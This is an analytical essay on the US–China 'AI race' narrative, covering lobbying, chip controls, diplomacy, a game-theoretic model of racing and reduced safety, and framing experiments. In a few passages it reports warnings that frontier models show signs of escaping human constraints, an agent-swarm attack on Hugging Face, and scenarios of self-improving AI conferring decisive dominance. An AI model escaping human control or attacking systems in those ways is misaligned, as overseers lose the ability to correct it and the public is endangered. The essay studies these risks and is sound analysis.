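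The day before the crash, the investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and the shock led the American government to found NASA and spend heavily on science education. The comparison presented a product release as a national defeat. The investor Kai-Fu Lee had already made the same comparison in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), about the victories of AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, over the best human Go players. He thought those victories had woken China up to AI.

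People drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said R1 proved that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI, although Trump had cancelled it the day R1 came out and was very unlikely to have been responding to it. Amodei concluded that controls on chip exports mattered more than ever, while others said the controls had proved a failure because DeepSeek had trained a strong model on weakened chips.

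### From the White House to the midterms

The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Pentagon in 2022. Trump soon ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan, and the government asked the public for suggestions.

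In its March 2025 submission for the federal AI plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". By Transformer's count, the submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, freedom to train models on copyrighted work, and relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal agencies. Google also asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. The plan, published in July as *Winning the Race*, opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. It called for fewer regulations, faster building and more military purchasing, and it discouraged states from writing their own rules.

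Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, draws on speeches, orders, hearings and company submissions to argue that the race frame has become a standard case against regulation. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month gained matters more to national security than any risk that oversight would reduce. He shows that the belief had support in both parties. The Republican Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell also said she wanted to win. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended partly by pointing to China. The ban did not become law.

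Abiri did not sample the documents systematically, and some fit his thesis badly. Anthropic's submission, for example, asked the government to remove obstacles to using AI, but also to have a strong federal ability to test powerful models. A company can use the race frame to ask for some kinds of oversight as well as to resist others. Abiri also describes a narrower version of the same pattern in China, where regulators in 2023 dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI but kept strict controls on content. He concedes that the evidence about Beijing's reasons is more circumstantial, because its deliberations are secret.

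Companies then took the argument to voters. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised over $100 million to support pro-AI candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Facebook's owner, Meta, launched two super PACs for state politics before the 2026 midterms. Meta also funded the American Edge Project, which told Americans in Facebook and television advertisements that they were in an AI race with China.

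### Why the story spreads

A race is easy to report because readers already know both sides and need no technical background to care who wins. Benchmarks also give journalists a score to report. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025. A journalist can report that as China catching up without explaining what the percentages measure. China's 2017 plan gave the race a deadline of 2030, which OpenAI was still using in 2025.

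Scores and deadlines also make the race sound better defined than it is. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) points out that a country can lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, factories, energy or the number of people who use AI, and that different countries may lead in different areas. He asks how large a lead would have to be, and how long it would have to last, to change what one country could do to the other. Most news reports about who is ahead do not address these points, and a politician who wants to raise the alarm gains nothing by doing so.

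This vagueness helps the story spread, because people with opposed aims can all use it.

| Who | When | What the race was said to require |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | 2018 | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| National Security Commission on AI | 2021 | More Pentagon spending and tighter export controls |
| Andreessen Horowitz's campaign | 2024 | The defeat of SB 1047 |
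| OpenAI | 2025 | Data centres, looser copyright rules, relief from state laws |
| Nvidia | 2025 | Fewer limits on selling chips abroad |
| Dario Amodei | 2026 | No powerful chips for China, and a slowdown no longer than the American lead |

The race frame can support opposite policies on selling chips to China. If the first country to build AGI wins, selling advanced chips to China helps it win. Officials under Biden mostly reasoned this way. Some of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near and measured victory by market share. Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, America should sell chips widely, because Chinese developers who cannot buy them will help China build its own chip industry. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Someone who hears only that America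 must beat China cannot tell which policy the speaker wants.

### How companies, officials and reporters cite one another

The story also gains authority from repetition. In January 2025 Trump signed an executive order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". When the government asked for comments, Google quoted that goal in its submission and welcomed it. In July the White House published a plan that began with the race for dominance. Each document could cite the others as evidence that the race was real, though none was written to test whether it was.

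Reporters spread the story when they repeat what officials tell them. In January 2025 Axios journalists wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". They accurately reported what the officials believed, and this was probably useful to readers. But once a belief appears in the news, a company can cite the coverage to a senator, who can then cite the company at a hearing that the same reporters cover.

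A more recent exchange began in September 2026, when Amodei wrote that he agreed with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. In November Bessent said on television that American AI companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A viewer who had heard both men might have taken these as two independent judgements, even though Amodei had presented his as agreement with Bessent.

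Officials and companies may agree because they are responding to the same facts, not because they copied one another. Those facts include statements from China. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must occupy the high ground in critical AI technologies, and in 2025 a prominent Chinese computer scientist, Gao Wen, described AI in *People's Daily* as a commanding height in competition between major powers. How far such statements reflect a race to AGI is disputed.

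### Strategic concern and commercial interest

Some people who warn about China have little to gain commercially. Government officials imposed the 2022 export controls, which cost American chipmakers a good deal of revenue. Governments had reasons to worry about a rival's AI before any company lobbied them, since better AI can help an army find targets and help spies break into computers. Transformer itself accepts that some believers in the race have legitimate concerns.

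Amodei has used the race to argue for both speed and restraint. He told senators in 2023 that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries. In 2024 he proposed that a coalition of democracies build AI quickly while denying rivals the chips they need to keep up. Semafor summarises his January 2026 essay as arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies while taking enough care to avoid catastrophe.

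By September Amodei had decided that the industry was moving too fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within a year. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, a step Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

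Amodei argues that American companies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead of China. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he says that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise take the safety risks that the American companies were trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided an accident, he writes, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones. For the same reason, he asked the US government to stop sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling.

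Amodei's argument is coherent if a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as he says. Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted that danger without demonstrating it. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that powerful AI could escape human control while assuming that the same systems would obey the Chinese state. This criticism only partly succeeds, because Amodei does mention the risk that Chinese projects would lose control of their systems. It applies best to the drones, since an army would need reliable AI to dominate anyone with them.

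The proposal also suits Anthropic's business. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost it no sales, because it doesn't make chips. Nvidia's belief that America wins by exporting suits its own business just as well. Since both companies' views match their interests, we can't use that to judge which of them is right. Amodei has made roughly the same argument about China for at least three years, which is some evidence that he believes it, though his advice about speed has changed. A company that cared only about its lead would also have had little reason to invite evaluators in before its competitors had to.

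Others immediately used the idea of a race with China to criticize Amodei's essay, which had asked for both restraint and chip controls. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, focused on the call for restraint, which he thought too soft on China, and sided with Trump, who was posting that week about the importance of winning. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry also attacked the essay, focusing on the chip controls, which it considered hostile.

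### Two rivals open a hotline

For much of 2026, American politicians treated cooperation with China on AI as suspect. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international regulation at an event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. By September he was leading the American side in talks with Beijing and called a meeting on trade and AI very successful, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

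Trump and Xi met at the White House a few days later. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Some compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Neither government said which incidents would qualify or what each would have to tell the other. The White House also announced that both sides would now refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Using the term for all AI makes today's chatbots sound like the hypothetical future systems that the two countries are supposedly racing to build.

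Neither side gave up the race. After the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), an account of a speech Bessent gave on 10 November. Bessent said in the speech that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, but he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praised the hotline and repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

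Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the disputes over AI chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Afterwards Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). He insisted that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, which he said would continue.

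The agreement sounds broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is hard to judge how much the new agreement adds, because neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A human could be "involved" by choosing each target or by pressing a button once at the start. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

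## How accurate is the race story, and what does believing it do?

The race story combines four claims: that the United States and China compete over AI, that they are pursuing the same goal, that the contest has a finish line, and that whoever crosses it first will dominate the other. Politicians and executives tend to offer evidence that the two countries compete, but base their policies on the claim that the winner will dominate.

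The best-known critic of the race story is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge. He calls it "the most dangerous fiction" because leaders who believe it might start the race it describes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's history of the race frame draws on a paper he co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his view.

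### Do the two countries compete?

The United States and China are clearly competing over AI. The United States restricts China's access to chips, China has planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI, and both countries' armed forces want the technology. China's government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

Chinese writers also describe a contest. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026) describes the major powers as investing heavily in a fierce competition to lead future development. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026), in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" is therefore defensible only for the stronger version of the story, in which China seeks superintelligence to dominate.

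The rivals also trade with each other. Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. Some American technology companies use Chinese models.

### Who is ahead?

Three times as many Americans think China is ahead in AI as think the United States is. In late June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults which country was more advanced in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Of these, 36% named China, 12% named the United States, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were unsure. People who use chatbots were more likely than others to name the United States (16% against 9%), but 36% of each group named China.

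But tests of AI models suggest that the strongest public ones come from American companies and that the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The most favourable evidence for China in 周's commentary is that Kimi K3, released in July by the Beijing company Moonshot, came fourth of 189 models in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of hacking skill. 周 concludes that the gap is narrowing, which may be right, but a model in fourth place is still behind the leaders. Public rankings also leave out the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly keep private.

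Some Chinese executives agree that their industry is behind. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the kind of risk that American companies were debating.

The 36% were therefore probably wrong if they had chatbots in mind. But Pew did not define "more advanced", and someone thinking of factory robots could defend a different answer. "About equal" also reasonably describes a gap of a few months. Years of warnings that China is catching up may have contributed to the result, but Pew did not ask people where they got their impressions.

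Mistakes about who is ahead can affect policy. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, though the United States was well ahead. His administration then built many more missiles. A similar campaign about AI would probably find an audience, since 43% of Americans told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for their country to lead in AI. Among Republicans the share was 54%, and among Democrats 34%.

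### Do they want the same thing?

China's most comprehensive AI strategy is the AI+ Initiative, which its State Council issued in August 2025. According to Transformer, it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its targets are for adoption, with smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population, and China's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the wording is cautious, and the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a state-led drive for AGI would require.

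In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published by The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts these development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He calls the idea of an escalating race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative".

He contrasts a government with companies. The US government has not announced an AGI project either. A congressional commission recommended one in 2024, modelled on the Manhattan Project, but Trump's 2025 plan focused on construction, exports and adoption. One of his advisers, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". A fairer comparison is between Chinese and American companies, which differ much less.

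Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is the clearest case. In July 2026 its co-founder Tang Jie told staff in a letter that the company would spend the next two years on long tasks, teams of autonomous agents, "complete self-training" and safety governance. *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走"三座大山"* (2026), a Chinese article, describes these as the route to AGI. Two days before the letter, Zhipu had raised HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) by selling new shares, and it planned to spend all of the money by the end of 2027. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the company was putting AGI ahead of quick profits. By November, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026), Tang was calling self-improving AI a critical path to AGI, while warning that it would make human oversight harder.

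Like Zhipu, Alibaba is pursuing AGI, which its chief executive has called the firm's primary objective. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report by researchers from leading universities and technology companies on how AI could come to refine its own abilities.

The funding gap between Chinese and American AI companies has also shrunk. Earlier in 2026, Transformer played down Chinese companies' AGI ambitions by noting that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In July, Zhipu raised twice its earlier total by selling shares. In October, DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Both sums are still small compared with Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing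 power.

"AGI" may mean different things in China and the United States. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think it requires a body that can act in the physical world, whereas most American labs expect to reach it by scaling language models. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

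In its issue of 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article also warned that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

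The essay makes it hard to argue that the idea of superintelligence is foreign to Chinese politics. But it is poor evidence of a race to build superintelligence, because 青原 sets no goal of getting there first. 青原 does not call for a slowdown either. The proposal is for international rules and cooperation, starting with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief, and 青原 blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. Some readers take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

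Other official signals are mixed. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences urged putting safety before speed. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried Anthropic's researchers. But Thorbecke notes that Beijing also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Chinese writers can also use safety as an argument against the United States in the rivalry. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (钟, 2026), on *Qiushi*'s website, presented the attack on Hugging Face as proof that America's market-led approach neglects safety.

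On this evidence, some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI with growing budgets, while the government mostly wants people and businesses to use AI. Nothing in the public record shows that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first in order to dominate other countries, though it could be doing so in secret.

### Is there a finish line, and does the winner dominate?

The best argument that the AI race has a finish line is that AI could take over AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". In this view, once AI can do most of the work of improving AI, progress no longer has to wait for human researchers. The leader's better models improve faster than anyone else's, so a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, such as huge drone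 swarms, cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, or missile defences that make nuclear deterrence useless. This decisive strategic advantage lets it force every other country to abandon its own AI programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that a lead of "mere months" could be enough.

The first step looks more plausible than it did when Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that a leader might at some point be able to make its advantage permanent.

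The claim that a small lead must grow is weaker. If progress accelerates in the same way in both countries and China starts six months behind, it will still reach each level six months after the United States. That six-month lead does become more valuable. If research runs ten times as fast as it used to, six months of work produces what once took five years, and the leader has those six months to turn a large but temporary advantage into a lasting one. The lead would lengthen only if something, such as a shortage of chips, held the follower back.

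Followers also have ways to catch up. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare call AI knowledge "leaky" because competitors quickly copy it. They argue that military AI has no finish line and that dangerous capabilities will keep accumulating. A Lowy Institute commentary expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence, and points out that the United States could not keep its atomic monopoly, which lasted four years.

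Dominating a nuclear power would be harder still. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. A country that saw its rival pulling ahead might also attack before the rival was ready. The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control what it has built, and no country wins if it cannot. The forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races* separates the premise that AI *could* give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage from the other premises needed to justify racing.

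None of these objections rules out dominance, and even a small chance of it would be reason enough for governments to plan. But there is much better support for a more modest version of the race frame, in which the country with the better models can find weaknesses in its rival's software first, equip its forces sooner and sell the AI that other countries come to depend on. A government can act on this version without believing in a finish line or treating every month of delay as a possible defeat.

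### How rivalry can reduce safety

A race can make AI more dangerous by leading developers to take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) shows this with a simple mathematical model.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

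Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *S*, the second team can win only by going below *S* − *D*. By going just below, it would win and succeed with a probability of almost *S* − *D*, so undercutting the leader is worth about *S* − *D* to it. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *S*, which is worth *S*(1 − *e*) to the second team. Undercutting therefore pays when

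*S* − *D* > *S*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *S* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can afford a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, because above that the second team would cut its own precautions and win. If *D*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. For a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*D*/*e*) | Chance of disaster | Value to second team of undercutting | Value to second team of holding back |
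|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match because *D*/*e* is the point where the second team gains nothing by undercutting. With the same lead and the same technology, greater enmity raises the chance of disaster from zero to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the second team's enmity enters the calculation above. If the United States is ahead, its safety depends much more on how bad an American victory looks to Chinese officials than on how Americans feel about China. A White House plan that opens with a race for "global dominance" could reduce safety by alarming those officials, even if no American developer reads it.

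In the model, chip controls allow more safety if they lengthen the American lead and less if they increase Chinese enmity. For example, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 allow a safety level of 0.5. If controls raise the lead to 0.3 and enmity to 0.6, safety stays at 0.5. If enmity rises to 0.75 instead, safety falls to 0.4. Supporters and opponents of the controls could therefore agree on the model and still disagree about whether the lead or enmity would rise more proportionally.

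More surprisingly, information increases the danger. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and 1. When neither team knows any capability, even its own, the chance of disaster is 50%. When both teams know both capabilities, it averages 67%, because a team that knows it is just behind has a reason to take more risks. With five fully informed teams, it is 83%. This complicates the case for AI companies publishing more about their models, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can damage the trust that agreements need.

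The model assumes much of what critics of the race story dispute. The race has a finish line and a single winner, precautions always slow a team down, and each team makes one choice with fixed capabilities. The model leaves out spying, regulation, bargaining and war, as well as disasters caused by teams that lose. Real rivals also have to guess at the size of the lead, since AI is harder to count than missiles. The numbers in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured enmity on this scale. Someone who believes that a rival's victory would mean permanent dictatorship may reasonably set enmity (*e*) close to 1, but should then expect both sides to take terrible risks.

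### What the race frame has changed

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual one. The distinction is hard to apply to past events, because the talk and the rivalry grew together. A government that restricts chip sales may be responding to talk of a race, to a real military threat or to both.

Of the race story's effects, weaker regulation has the best evidence. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race frame "a critical asset for US AI firms", and advertisements for the proposed ban on state AI laws warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare. Trump gave American leadership as his reason for hesitating over new guardrails. But the ban failed in 2025, and California passed its safety law, SB 53, despite years of warnings about China. Companies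 would probably have opposed regulation anyway, citing cost or innovation, but the frame gave them an argument that is valuable even when it fails, because it appeals to both parties.

The evidence on cooperation is more mixed. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it describes exactly how race framing can hinder cooperation. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo warns that the American approach could upend progress towards global safety rules. Yet the American and Chinese governments agreed on a hotline in September 2026, and on 20 November Trump said that he and Xi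 would create "joint guardrails" for AI. Rivalry has delayed cooperation but not prevented it, and may even have encouraged it, as the fear of nuclear war once encouraged arms control.

A self-fulfilling race is the most serious of the claimed effects and the hardest to demonstrate. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American restrictions lead a cornered China to seek leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait, and each response justifies the next. Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet racing to superintelligence but might feel compelled to if the story takes hold. Xu's view that Chinese model makers "may need to speed up their pace" fits this prediction. So does Zhipu's self-training plan, but Zhipu may be copying the most successful companies in its industry, which it would do even without a rivalry between the two countries.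 A decision by Beijing to pool the country's chips in a single AGI project would be much stronger evidence, especially if officials gave American plans as the reason.

Some critics also fear that talk of an AI race casts suspicion on people of Chinese descent. The evidence comes from the wider contest with China over technology. Between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics. The department ended it partly because many people believed that it treated researchers with ties to China more harshly. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The survey did not ask about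 AI specifically and ended before ChatGPT appeared, so it cannot show what the AI race frame has added. If that frame had the same effect, the harm would be large, because American AI research relies heavily on people who grew up in China, and driving them away would also help China.

Defenders of the race frame reply that it gets governments to take security seriously. Even Sacks, who doubts the frame, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Pentagon has asked for much more money for AI, and under the 2025 plan, federal agencies are to test frontier models for national security risks. At a Johns Hopkins debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman and the former congressman Will Hurd argued that chip controls give the United States a real advantage. Gorman quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, who complained that money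 had never been his company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was.

The reply is fair, but security against a rival is different from safety. Spending on military AI does little to keep a model under its developers' control, and may add to the pressure to deploy models early. Some spending serves both purposes. For example, if American companies guarded their most powerful models better against theft, they would protect their lead and keep dangerous systems away from criminals, without giving Beijing much new reason to fear them.

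## Do descriptions of AI change what people think?

Arguments about how to talk about AI usually assume that the wording affects what people think. Critics fear that describing AI development as a race makes people more hostile to China, and that describing AI in human terms makes readers trust chatbots too much. Researchers have seldom tested such claims. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and only about 31 (12.4%) used survey experiments.

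### How a framing experiment works

In a framing experiment, researchers assign people at random to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. They usually include a control group, which reads a neutral text or nothing. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the texts caused the difference.

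An ordinary survey cannot show whether descriptions of AI change what people think. If people who read a lot of AI news are also more afraid of AI, the news may have frightened them, or frightened people may look for more news. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) has a similar problem. Among 2,000 Americans, those more familiar with AI cared more about the United States leading in it, even after the researchers adjusted for sex, education and age. RAND infers that many Americans want to seize the technology's opportunities. But people who already care about national power may follow AI more closely, and the researchers did not adjust for political views.

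Survey questions also contain frames. RAND asked people to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, where 10 meant "critical to U.S. national interest", and interpreted the 72% who chose 6 or more as a "resounding yes". A year later, Pew Research Center offered answers in words instead. Fewer than half called American leadership extremely or very important, and 22% called it not too or not at all important. Opinion may have changed, but the different answer scales could explain much of the gap.

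### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 many AI scientists and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such warnings drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. In a *Noema* magazine essay that summer, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two other researchers argued that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and scientists from problems such as mass surveillance and disinformation. The Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch has made the same complaint. A British House of Lords committee also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article adds that neither side of the argument pays enough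 attention to people in poorer countries.

Many critics also doubt that the danger is real. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) disputes two 2025 publications that forecast human extinction or obsolescence within a decade. The philosopher Huw Price responds to a similarly skeptical *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Researchers can't settle this disagreement by studying readers, but they can test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about other harms.

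Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three experiments to test whether descriptions of AI change what people think. They recruited 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

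The table shows how the answers of people who read about existential risk differed from the control group's. A dash means the experiment did not include that rating.

| Rating (scale) | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
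| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, raising their ratings by an average of about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. The only sign of distraction came in May, when readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. Without a correction, three or four of 69 tests would be expected to look significant by luck. The drop did not recur in the larger June experiment.

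The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim that long-term AI risks distract people from present harms "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes says more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. Her version fits the evidence better because the experiments measured how worried people were just after reading five headlines, and someone can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten.

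Talk of existential risk could push other harms off the agendas of newspapers and governments, even if it doesn't make any reader care less about them. A front page has space for only a few stories, and a committee that spends the morning on superintelligence cannot spend it on biased hiring software. The forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* argues that this probably has not happened. By 2024, the three large American newspapers in the Virginia Tech thesis were covering disinformation and job losses as well as extinction, which fits that view. But nobody knows how much they would have written about present harms without the extinction debate. Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing hearing hours and public funding before and after the 2023 statement.

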